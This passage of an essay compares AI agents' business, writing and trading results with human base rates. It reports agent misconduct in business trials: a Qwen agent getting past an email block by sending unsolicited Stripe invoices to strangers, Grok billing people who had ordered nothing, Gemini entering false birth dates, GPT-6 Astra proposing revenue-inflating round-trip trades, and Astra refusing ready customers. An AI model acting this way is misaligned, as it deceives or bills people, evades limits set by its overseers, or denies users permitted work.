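| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising, but it won because Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

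Astra's calculation was nevertheless correct for this test, because an agent that left all its money in the bank would have lost nothing and finished ahead of all three models. CoffeeBench avoids this problem because its firms have daily costs. Sugiura and colleagues included a roaster that only waited, and it lost $2,806. Real businesses with rent or staff also lose money by waiting, while someone selling from a website at home can stop spending almost completely.

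Fable's five businesses better show what an agent can sell. One made funeral programs for same-day delivery, and another wrote the energy-code reports that American builders need for a permit. Together, these two brought in $654, while the other three brought in about $44. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338 from two customers, but also the largest loss, $503. The report business had four customers and lost $134.

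All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% implies roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640 in revenue instead of $698. Fable's businesses lost $1,013 in total, so even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfill, they would still have ended slightly short of breaking even.

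Faisal does not say which businesses the 4% figure covers, but a typical one presumably has been open for more than three days and has some reviews from earlier customers. A brand-new website run by a person might also convert fewer than 4% of clicks, but nobody measured that.

The losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. That cost could be larger than everything in the table. The 15 businesses lost $2,742 in total, or about $183 each. In a similar test where the computing cost was published, seven agents used about $2,800 worth in 72 hours, or about $400 each. Accounts like these would normally leave out a human founder's time too, since most founders do not pay themselves in the first three days.

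### Seven agents told to make money

That similar test came from Bottleneck Labs, a small research company that had first tested a single agent. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 to spend and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent spent about $100, but Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, presumably because it also counts the cost of running the model. The company was impressed by the agent's engineering, but found that the agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

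Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial. Seven agents, each using a different company's model, received $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments. Their instruction was, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours they had spent about $360 and earned nothing, apart from $5 that the Grok agent had paid itself.

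The agents hardly tried to advertise. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and the seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors between them. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying something, there would be a 64% chance of no sales. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the lack of revenue about whether the agents' products were any good.

The agents sent 2,797 emails instead. The Grok agent collected about 780 addresses of people who had posted on a technology forum that they were looking for work, and offered to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. The Qwen agent offered to check the quality of people's software and emailed them free reports. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which automatically emails customers when a business invoices them. It sent 50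 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. The Grok agent sent another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled all the invoices.

Most of the agents also spent most of their time waiting. One paused itself for more than 40 hours in a row during the 72-hour trial. A human founder would have slept for perhaps 24 hours over those three days.

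### What three days can show

Most businesses started by people would also have spent more than they had earned after three days. Someone who opens a bakery has usually paid for an oven, a deposit and flour before selling any bread. Online businesses cost less to start, but their owners still have to pay for advertising before they know what works. As noted earlier, about 78% of new American workplaces survive their first year, and many of those must have been losing money at the end of their first week.

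In the best run in CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 spent heavily on customers and product development at the start, and by day 30 its $1 million had shrunk to about $626,000. It finished with $12.6 million. If Chen and colleagues had stopped the run after a month, they would have recorded a 37% loss and might have concluded that the agent was bad at business. They also told agents to make as much as possible in 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with.

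An early loss is not a sign of later success either. More than half of the runs in CEO-Bench ended in bankruptcy, and those companies also spent money early on. A short test can't show whether an early investment will pay off.

No human founders took part in MMM-Bench or in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials. The right comparison would be a group of people who each received $1,000, a web address and 77 hours to invent a business and sell something under the same rules. Some might make a profit, perhaps by selling a skill they already had, but many would probably sell nothing. Without such a group, we can't conclude from 15 losses in 15 attempts that the agents did worse than people. Fifteen attempts are also too few to rule out a modest success rate, as explained in a later section.

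According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The test results fit the first claim, but only for a few days around the start of December, when some of the demand was for Christmas services. The second claim is harder to support from MMM-Bench alone. One model made eleven sales in three days, a promising start for a new seller, but only a longer test, or a second one with later models, could show how quickly agents are approaching a profit.

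### Failures that a longer test would not excuse

Some of the failures had nothing to do with the short time allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away customers who were ready to pay, because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. According to Faisal, one of them was a Santa actor who was available in time. Most shop assistants would have accepted the order, or at least asked the manager.

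Astra's other refusals are harder to judge. It would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help. This slowed it down, but accepting terms creates a legal agreement, which an AI agent may not have the authority to make. It would be sensible for a new employee to refuse to sign contracts for the company. The ranking can't distinguish this caution from the kind that loses customers.

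Gemini 4 Neon needed less help than the other two models, partly because it was less honest. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling this "a false statement about identity". Scoring agents by how rarely they ask for help would therefore make the less honest agent look more capable.

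The invoices are a clearer case, because sending one requires no luck or established reputation, and lack of time does not explain why the Qwen agent billed strangers for work they had not ordered. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Some people who start businesses also send bogus invoices, but presumably only a very small share do. In this trial, two of the seven agents did so within three days.

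These failures also don't show that the agents lacked ability. Working out that Stripe's invoices would get past a limit on email took some ingenuity. In CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target to see whether the agents would cheat to meet it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two most profitable models, proposed that the rival firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had earned slightly more, refused every such proposal, while other models often accepted.

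A test that counts only money can reward this behavior. If a single recipient had paid the Qwen agent's smallest invoice, the agent would have earned $49, more than the other six earned from customers in the whole trial. MMM-Bench prevented that shortcut by banning contact with strangers, and CoffeeBench excludes the prices of back-and-forth trades when it values a firm's remaining stock. Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent only by its final bank balance, with no adjustment for deceiving a supplier.

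## Writing a bestseller

Bestseller lists rank books only by copies sold, much as Vending-Bench 2 scores only the money left in the bank. Sales depend on the writing, but also on the author's name, the publisher, the marketing and a good deal of luck.

### What counts as a bestseller

The New York Times publishes the best-known American bestseller list. *Success in books* (Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Each week, unnamed retailers report their sales to the newspaper, which weights the figures to represent shops nationwide. It then ranks books by copies sold that week, with separate lists for formats such as hardcovers and paperbacks. If a book appears just once, even in last place, its publisher can call it a New York Times bestseller from then on. About a quarter of the hardcovers on the lists appeared for only one week.

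Yucesoy and colleagues compared the hardcover bestseller lists from 2008 to 2016 with BookScan's records of print sales at American retailers, and found that a book typically needed to sell only 1,000 to 10,000 copies in a week to make a list. The middle book on the fiction list usually sold 4,000 to 8,000 copies, and the middle nonfiction book 2,000 to 6,000. Both figures rose to about 15,000 or more in early January, after the holiday shopping. *Grain Brain*, by the neurologist David Perlmutter, had its best sales in December but dropped off the list because other books were selling even better.

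The list is based on sales in a single week, so a book that sells 1,500 copies every week for a year may never appear on it, while one that sells 6,000 in its first week and almost none afterwards probably will. *The Slippery Year*, a memoir by Melanie Gideon, made the list but sold fewer than 5,000 copies in its first year.

An author can also buy a place on the list. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) describes a business book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, whose authors hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. This came to light in 1995, and the Times began printing a dagger beside books with bulk sales. According to Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?*, some buyers avoid the dagger by calling shops to check that they report to the Times and then placing orders too small to look suspicious.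 At $30 a copy, 5,000 hardcovers cost $150,000. A rich author, or an AI agent with enough money, could in principle produce a bestseller that nobody had read.

Other bestseller lists use different measures. Amazon Charts includes e-books and audiobooks, while Publishers Weekly uses BookScan's print figures. Amazon also ranks books within thousands of narrow categories, and in a category with few sales, a handful in a day can be enough for first place and a bestseller label. A claim that an AI has written a bestseller could therefore mean that the book had 100,000 readers or that it sold a few copies in one day.

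### How many books get there

Yucesoy and colleagues counted 4,493 different titles on the hardcover lists in 410 weeks, or about 570 a year, though they report "less than 500" in their summary. More than 100,000 new titles came out each year in the United States at the time, so fewer than one in 175 reached these lists.

Including today's self-published books lowers the rate greatly. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 4.17 million American titles with a registered book number in 2025, more than 3.5 million of them self-published. If the hardcover lists still have room for about 570 titles a year, one title in 7,300 gets on. Leaving out the self-published books raises this to about one in 1,200. The chance of reaching any Times list is higher, because the Times also has lists for paperbacks, e-books and children's books. But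 nobody counts the manuscripts that authors abandoned or could not sell to a publisher, so the success rate per attempted book must be lower than the rate per title.

Bestseller lists also have a fixed number of places, so a book can enter one only by keeping another book off, whereas a start-up can reach a $1 billion valuation without pushing another start-up below that mark. If AI tripled the number of new titles, the base rate for all titles would fall by two-thirds, even if people wrote as well as before.

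Sales figures give a better idea of ordinary success. One widely repeated figure comes from a 2022 trial in which the US government stopped the publisher Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. A government lawyer said that of 58,000 titles published each year, half "sell fewer than one dozen books." Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers publishing, repeated the figure without a source and has since called this her most consequential reporting mistake.

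Kristen McLean, an analyst at BookScan, tried to reproduce the figure and could not. She looked at new books from ten of the largest publishers over 52 weeks and found 45,571 of them. Adding up the sales bands she published gives these shares:

| Print copies sold in the US in 52 weeks | Share of new books from ten large publishers |
|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 0.4% |
| 10,000 or more | 6.7% |
| 5,000 or more | 12.3% |
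| 1,000 or more | 33.9% |
| Fewer than 12 | 14.7% |

So about one in seven of these books sold fewer than a dozen copies, rather than half. Even that probably overstates how many failed, because BookScan leaves out e-books, audiobooks, library sales and copies that authors sell themselves. McLean also counted each ISBN separately, so the hardcover and paperback of one book counted as two. Books that came out near the end of the year had little time to sell.

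Friedman also cites a 2021 BookScan figure that 98% of the books publishers released in 2020 sold fewer than 5,000 copies. In McLean's data, the share is 88%. Both figures can be right because McLean left out small publishers, whose books mostly sell fewer copies. A book from a large publisher was therefore about six times as likely to sell at least 5,000 copies as the average book across all publishers.

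An author's name matters even more. The 2,468 novels on the hardcover lists came from 854 authors, who published 5,396 hardcovers in the same period. That means 46% of their hardcovers became bestsellers. This figure is inflated because Yucesoy and colleagues included only authors with at least one bestseller. If we remove one bestseller per author, 36% of the remaining books still made the list. The thriller writer James Patterson published 94 hardcovers in under eight years, often with co-authors, and 51 were bestsellers.

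Among bestselling fiction authors who began publishing in 2008 or later, 120 out of 145 reached the list with their first hardcover. This high share reflects survivorship bias, since the 145 exclude the many first novelists who never had a bestseller. The 120 average out to roughly 15 successful first novels a year over the whole period.

*Success in books* (Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues, 2019) tried to predict sales before publication and found that the publishing house was a strong factor in every genre. For thrillers and mysteries, the author's earlier sales were also very important. An unknown author with an excellent manuscript has neither a famous publisher nor earlier sales, and an AI system selling a novel under its own name would start in the same position.

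### The same songs in eight worlds

A famous author, like a founder who has succeeded before, may benefit from skill or from reputation. Researchers can't separate the two using ordinary sales figures, because each book comes out only once. To find out how much luck matters, they would have to release the same works several times to similar audiences that didn't know about one another.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and attracted 14,341 listeners, mostly from a site for teenagers. Each listener could play songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier listeners in their own world had downloaded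 each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The group without download counts provided a measure of quality, or at least of how much this audience liked a song without being influenced by others' choices. The rankings in the eight worlds differed more than they would have if quality decided everything. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. For example, Duncan Watts wrote in the New York Times in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

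Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. Salganik and colleagues ran one version of the experiment with the songs in random order and another with the most downloaded songs at the top of the page. Ranking the songs made success more unequal and harder to predict. Something similar happens when visitors to an unfamiliar town choose between two restaurants. If the first few happen to pick the same one, later visitors see people at its tables and join them.

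A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether songs could become popular just by appearing to be. The researchers showed new listeners inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs seemed to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A bestseller list is also a ranking. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi that being named a bestseller has a "snowball effect" on sales. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets have advertising, critics and prominent displays. We can therefore learn little about an author's skill, or an AI system's, from one bestseller or one flop, just as we can learn little about a founder's skill from their first company.

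### Judging prose without the author's name

Researchers can compare writing more fairly than sales, because they can hide who wrote each passage. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American creative writing programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. The judges, 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated general readers, then chose between a human passage and an AI passage. The writers never judged their own work.

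When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers more often thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, the trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%.

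*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal among experts. They preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons before the AI was fine-tuned, and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Some expert writers who had preferred the AI passages said the result made them doubt their own taste.

Unlike the business simulations, these experiments have a human baseline on the same task. The AI models date from 2024, so current ones may need less help to compete. But 450 words is less than two pages, and a novel has to hold together for about 200 times as long. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Before the models were fine-tuned, the readers' agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority's choice is therefore a poor guide to what any particular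 reader will enjoy.

AI models have recognizable habits in how they construct a story. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by people and by five AI models, all written from the same 10,272 prompts. A program that looked only at narrative choices, not wording, scored 93.9 out of 100 at separating human from AI stories, even after the researchers had edited the stories for style. The five models made similar choices, while the human stories were more unusual. This similarity might hurt an AI novel's chances with a prize jury, but it may matter much less in romance or crime, where many readers return for the same kinds of plot.

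Knowing that an AI wrote a story might also change how much people like it. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested this with short fiction and found only differences small enough to be chance. Stories with a human label received an average rating of 4.72, those with an AI label 4.52 and those with no label 4.37. But Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a company that publishes only AI-generated novels, said, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine", according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Both may be right, because people in an experiment read the story they are given, while shoppers who dislike the label can buy another book.

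### AI-written books that people bought

"Coral Hart", the pen name of a romance author in South Africa, published more than 200 novels in 2025 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Indie Author Magazine (2026) reports that the novels appeared under 21 pen names, sold about 50,000 copies altogether and brought in a six-figure sum, though none was a bestseller. They averaged about 250 copies each. Hart had previously published 10 to 12 books a year and already knew how to sell romance novels, so a beginner with the same software might have done much worse.

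Bill Johns relied on AI more completely. According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, Johns has put 445 books on Amazon, all written entirely by ChatGPT, and some have never sold a copy. He tries to produce ten new ones a week, the most Amazon allows.

Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, self-published in February 2025, got much further than most self-published books. It initially received positive reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette, one of the largest publishers, released it in Britain that fall and planned an American edition. Then a detection tool classified about 78% of the text as AI-generated, and Hachette canceled the American edition in March 2026. The British edition had sold about 1,800 copies, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. Ballard denies writing the book with AI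 and has suggested that an associate who edited it may have used AI. If the detection tool was right, largely AI-written prose can win over a major publisher, though this case is not evidence that it can become a bestseller.

Cases like these reach the news because they are unusual. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues instead took a random sample of 14,419 mostly self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and ran the full text of each through an AI detector. Books with more than 25% of their text attributed to AI made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales around the time of their release.

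The gap was wider among the top sellers. Only 10% of the novels in the top 5% by early sales had substantial AI text, and 73% had no detected AI text. These shares imply that about 2.7% of the books with substantial AI text reached the top group, less than half the rate of about 6.2% for books with no detected AI text.

Despite that lower rate, some books with substantial AI text sold very well. One sold 80,431 copies for $643,000, and Chakrabarty and colleagues traced $1.7 million in sales to eight titles under a single author's name. Most hardcovers on the New York Times lists sell between 10,000 and 100,000 copies in their first year, so an AI-assisted novel has matched the sales of many books on those lists. Books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026, up from almost nothing in early 2023.

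It's harder to say how much AI contributed to that success. A person may have written nearly three-quarters of a book in the substantial group, and detecting AI text doesn't show who thought of the plot, chose the cover or paid for the advertisements. The detector, which Krass reports was Pangram, can also miss AI text. In the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, Pangram caught 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Some of the successful books with no detected AI may therefore contain a lot of AI text.

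Authors who use AI also differ from those who don't. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that readers used AI books much less than other books, as measured mainly by the number of ratings each book received. But inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were more likely to adopt AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained, so most of the gap reflects who was publishing the AI books.

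In none of these cases did an AI system write, publish and promote a successful book on its own. Human bestsellers are rarely the work of one person either. Publishers supply editors and publicists, and Yucesoy and colleagues note that professional writers help with most books by celebrities. A model working alone should therefore be compared with a person who has no more help than it does, and a novelist who uses AI and hires an editor with one who only hires an editor.

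### Ninety thousand songs a day

AI has made it much easier to try to write a bestseller. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel found that average use per book fell, but the number of modestly successful books rose simply because there were so many more books.

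Music has gone further in the same direction. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share is still 85%, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

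AI songs get a small share of listening on Deezer, but not necessarily because listeners have rejected them. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the small share to the service keeping tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations. AI songs also compete with decades of famous recordings, as new songs by unknown human bands do. Deezer's figures therefore don't show whether a new AI song does worse than a new human one.

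Deezer's upload figures show how many attempts lie behind any AI hit. The service receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day, or 33 million a year. To illustrate with invented hit numbers, suppose one in a million became a hit. There would be 33 AI hits a year, and each might prompt an article about machines that can write hit songs. If uploads then doubled and hits rose to 40, there would be more AI hits than ever, but the success rate would have fallen from 1 in a million to about 0.6 in a million. A songwriter who wrote 200 songs over a career and had one hit would attract far less attention than the machines, despite a success rate at least 5,000 times as high. A later section gives the formula for the chance of at least one success in many tries.

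## Beating index funds

Most professional investors fail to beat the stock market, and most would probably still fail even if they all became much better at their jobs. Reputation should matter less in investing than in publishing, because an unknown investor can buy a share at the same price as a famous one, while a first-time novelist needs a publisher and readers. In that respect, beating the market seems a fairer test of ability than writing a bestseller.

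People who pick stocks are usually measured against an index fund. An index such as the S&P 500 tracks the combined value of about 500 large American companies, and a fund that follows it buys shares in all of them, in proportion to what each is worth. Nobody at the fund has to judge which companies will do well. An active fund pays managers to make that judgment, and it beats the index if their choices return more after fees.

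### Why the average investor can't win

*The Arithmetic of Active Management*, a three-page paper by the economist William Sharpe (1991), explains why active investors do worse, on average, than index funds after costs. It opens with claims Sharpe meant to refute, including that any graduate of a certain unnamed business school should be able to beat an index fund.

Suppose all the shares in a country are worth $100 billion and return 10% in a year, a gain of $10 billion. Index funds own $40 billion of the shares. They hold the same mix as the market, so they also earn 10%, or $4 billion. Active investors own the other $60 billion and together earn the remaining $6 billion, which is also 10%.

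Active investors average less than index funds because their costs are higher. If the market returns 10%, index funds charge 0.1%, and active investors spend 1% on managers, research and trading, then index funds return 9.9% and active investors average 9%. Some active investors will do far better, but if half of the active money earns 14% before costs, the other half must earn 6%.

If every active investor became twice as good at analyzing companies, they would still own the same $60 billion of shares between them, so they would still divide the same $6 billion. (If their analysis made companies more profitable, the whole market would rise, but index funds would gain just as much.) Beating the index therefore depends on doing better than other active investors, just as finishing in the top half of a marathon depends on outrunning other runners, however hard everyone trains.

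Sharpe's argument is about the average dollar, so a majority of investors can beat the index in a given year if the rest do badly enough. It also assumes that index funds never have to trade. Lasse Pedersen objects in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and that indexes replace some of their members, so even index funds must trade regularly. Active managers as a group can profit from this trading, but the record of actual funds suggests that the profit covers only part of their fees.

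### How many funds win

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 and earns money from funds that track it, has published a scorecard of active funds since 2002. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. That was better than the 79% that trailed in 2025, perhaps because shares in smaller companies did unusually well and managers could buy some of them. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports only three years out of 25 in which most large-company funds beat the index.

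Fewer funds beat the index over longer periods. In the ten years to the end of 2025, 85.6% of 937 large-company funds trailed the S&P 500, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*. Among 2,456 American stock funds of all kinds, 80% trailed the broader S&P 1500 in 2025, and 90.4% did over ten years. Swedroe reports a twenty-year figure of 95.0% in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*.

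Fees are only part of the explanation. When Ganti and colleagues added them back, 77.9% of the large-company funds still trailed over ten years. This can be consistent with Sharpe's argument that active and index investors earn the same before costs, because funds pay trading costs on top of their fees and are only some of the active investors. The scorecard also counts every fund equally, however much money it holds.

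Counting funds instead of dollars can make a big difference. In 2025, 82.5% of "large-cap core" funds, which buy a broad mix of large companies, trailed the S&P 500. But Ganti reports that the average dollar in these funds earned 19.7%, more than the index's 17.9%, because larger funds did better. According to LeCompte in *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?*, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue for counting the share of fund assets that outperform. That share better reflects how investors did, while the share of funds that outperform is closer to a success rate for managers.

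To avoid survivorship bias, the scorecard counts any fund that closes or merges as a failure. This is strict, since a fund could be ahead of the index when it merges, but leaving out all closed and merged funds would be worse. Only 47.3% of American stock funds lasted the full twenty years. If the scorecard ignored the rest, the success rate would rise from 5% to nearly 11% without any fund having performed better.

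An index has no costs, but investors have to pay something to own a fund that tracks it. Morningstar (2026), an investment research firm, therefore compares active funds with actual passive funds, which are slightly easier to beat. Even so, 75% of active funds trailed over ten years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026). Among funds that buy large, fast-growing companies, fewer than 1% beat passive funds over twenty years.

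### Ten good years in a row

Some funds beat the index for years, which can happen by luck even though their managers credit skill. Suppose each fund has an even chance of beating the index each year, whatever happened the year before. Its chance of doing so ten years in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Among 3,000 such funds, about three would manage it without any skill.

Real funds have worse odds. With a 30% chance of beating the index each year, only about one fund in 170,000 would do it ten years in a row, so such a streak would be hard to attribute to luck. But this calculation also wrongly assumes that each year's result is independent of the others. A fund that owns mostly technology shares will probably keep beating the index for as long as technology shares do.

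The records of large-company funds can be a misleading guide to whether success is luck. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* that only 4.5% of the 334 funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. Chance alone would keep 6.25% there. They take this as evidence that success is usually luck, though the gap is only about six funds. Among funds in the top half in 2023, however, 49% stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

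A change in which kinds of shares were rising explains the funds' poor results from 2021 and good results from 2023 better than a change in their managers' skill does. In the same scorecard, almost half of the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter from 2020 to 2022 ranked in the top quarter over the next three years.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, 2010) tested about 3,000 American stock funds from 1984 to 2006 more carefully. Fama and French first estimated each fund's alpha, the part of its return that exposure to the market and to well-known types of shares doesn't explain. They subtracted this alpha from the fund's monthly returns to create an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but a true alpha of zero. They then drew months at random to make new histories for all the imaginary funds, repeated this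 10,000 times and recorded how good the best ones looked through luck alone.

Few funds showed enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the funds' expenses back to their returns, they found some skilled managers and some unusually poor ones. The average dollar invested in the funds roughly matched the market before costs and trailed it by about 1% a year after costs, much as Sharpe would have expected.

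### People who trade for a living

Day traders buy and sell within the same day, usually with their own money. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Brad Barber and colleagues, 2014) studied individual day traders in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006, several hundred thousand people in a typical year. Less than 1% could reliably earn more after fees than the market would explain. But those few seem to have been skilled. The 500 best traders of one year earned an average of 0.38% a day after fees the following year, which they would not have done if they had only been lucky.

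*Day Trading for a Living?* (Fernando Chague and colleagues, 2020) followed everyone who, between 2013 and 2015, began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with the market. Of 19,646 beginners, 1,551 persisted for at least 300 days. Of those, 97% lost money and 17 people, or 1.1%, earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. If nobody who quit had been earning that much, the rate among all beginners was about 0.1%.

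These human rates use different definitions of success:

| Outcome | Reference class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026 | Active US large-company funds | 33% |
| Beat the S&P 500 in 2025 | Active US large-company funds | 21% |
| Beat the S&P 500 over ten years | 937 active US large-company funds | 14% |
| Beat the S&P 1500 over twenty years | Active US stock funds | 5% |
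| Earned more than the minimum wage | Brazilian day traders who lasted 300 days | 1.1% |
| Reliably earned abnormal returns after fees | Taiwanese day traders | Under 1% |

An AI agent that beat the S&P 500 for six months would have done what a third of large-company funds did. It would have to stay ahead of the index until the 2040s to match the funds that beat it over twenty years.

### AI models with $10,000 each

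The best-known AI trading contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%, though Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. Together, the six models lost about 30% of their money.

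Nof1 then ran a season of trading in American technology shares. A student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, dates it from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of Grok, each entered four contests, starting each one with $10,000. In one contest, Nof1 told the models how their rivals were doing, and in another it had them use a lot of borrowed money. Only six of the 32 entries made a profit, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

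Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Frequent trading raises costs, and costs are why Sharpe's average active investor trails the index. Qwen3 Max had won the first season but did not repeat its win.

Other public contests have gone only a little better. ThinkAdvisor cites a blog that tracked 11 contests, in which at least one model made money every time but the median model made money in only two. More encouragingly, the article also reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time. But it doesn't give the base rate, and if 68% of the estimates went up, always answering "up" would have scored just as well.

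*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger group of agents, which traded 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency. A Qwen model managed each account for 21 days in February and March 2026, trading 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost just over half its value. The rules were harsh, because every trade cost 2.3% and the game periodically eliminated the weakest coin. At that cost, trading the whole account 30 times would have halved it even if prices had never moved.

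Barton and colleagues also ran a second group of agents, mostly with pretend money at real prices, and compared them with retail traders on the same cryptocurrency exchange. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of 117 active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of 4,828 retail accounts. These accounts are the closest thing to a human baseline in any of these trading tests, though some may have been automated. Relative to account size, the agents took on four to five times as much market exposure as the retail traders. They also borrowed as heavily to trade volatile coins as less volatile ones.

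### An AI analyst with thirty years of data

By far the best result for AI comes from a simulation in which Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues used an "AI analyst" they had built to adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 American stock funds from 1990 to 2020. It beat 93% of the managers, according to *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025). Each quarter, the managers had earned an average of $2.8 million more than their benchmarks, and the analyst's changes added another $17.1 million. The researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and didn't find one.

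The analyst is a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, not a chatbot. It used 170 public variables, such as company size, trading volume and interest rates. Each quarter it replaced holdings it predicted would do badly with similar shares it predicted would do better, keeping the fund's risk and number of holdings about the same. The portfolio was then reset to the human manager's actual holdings, so the study amounts to more than 100 separate three-month tests.

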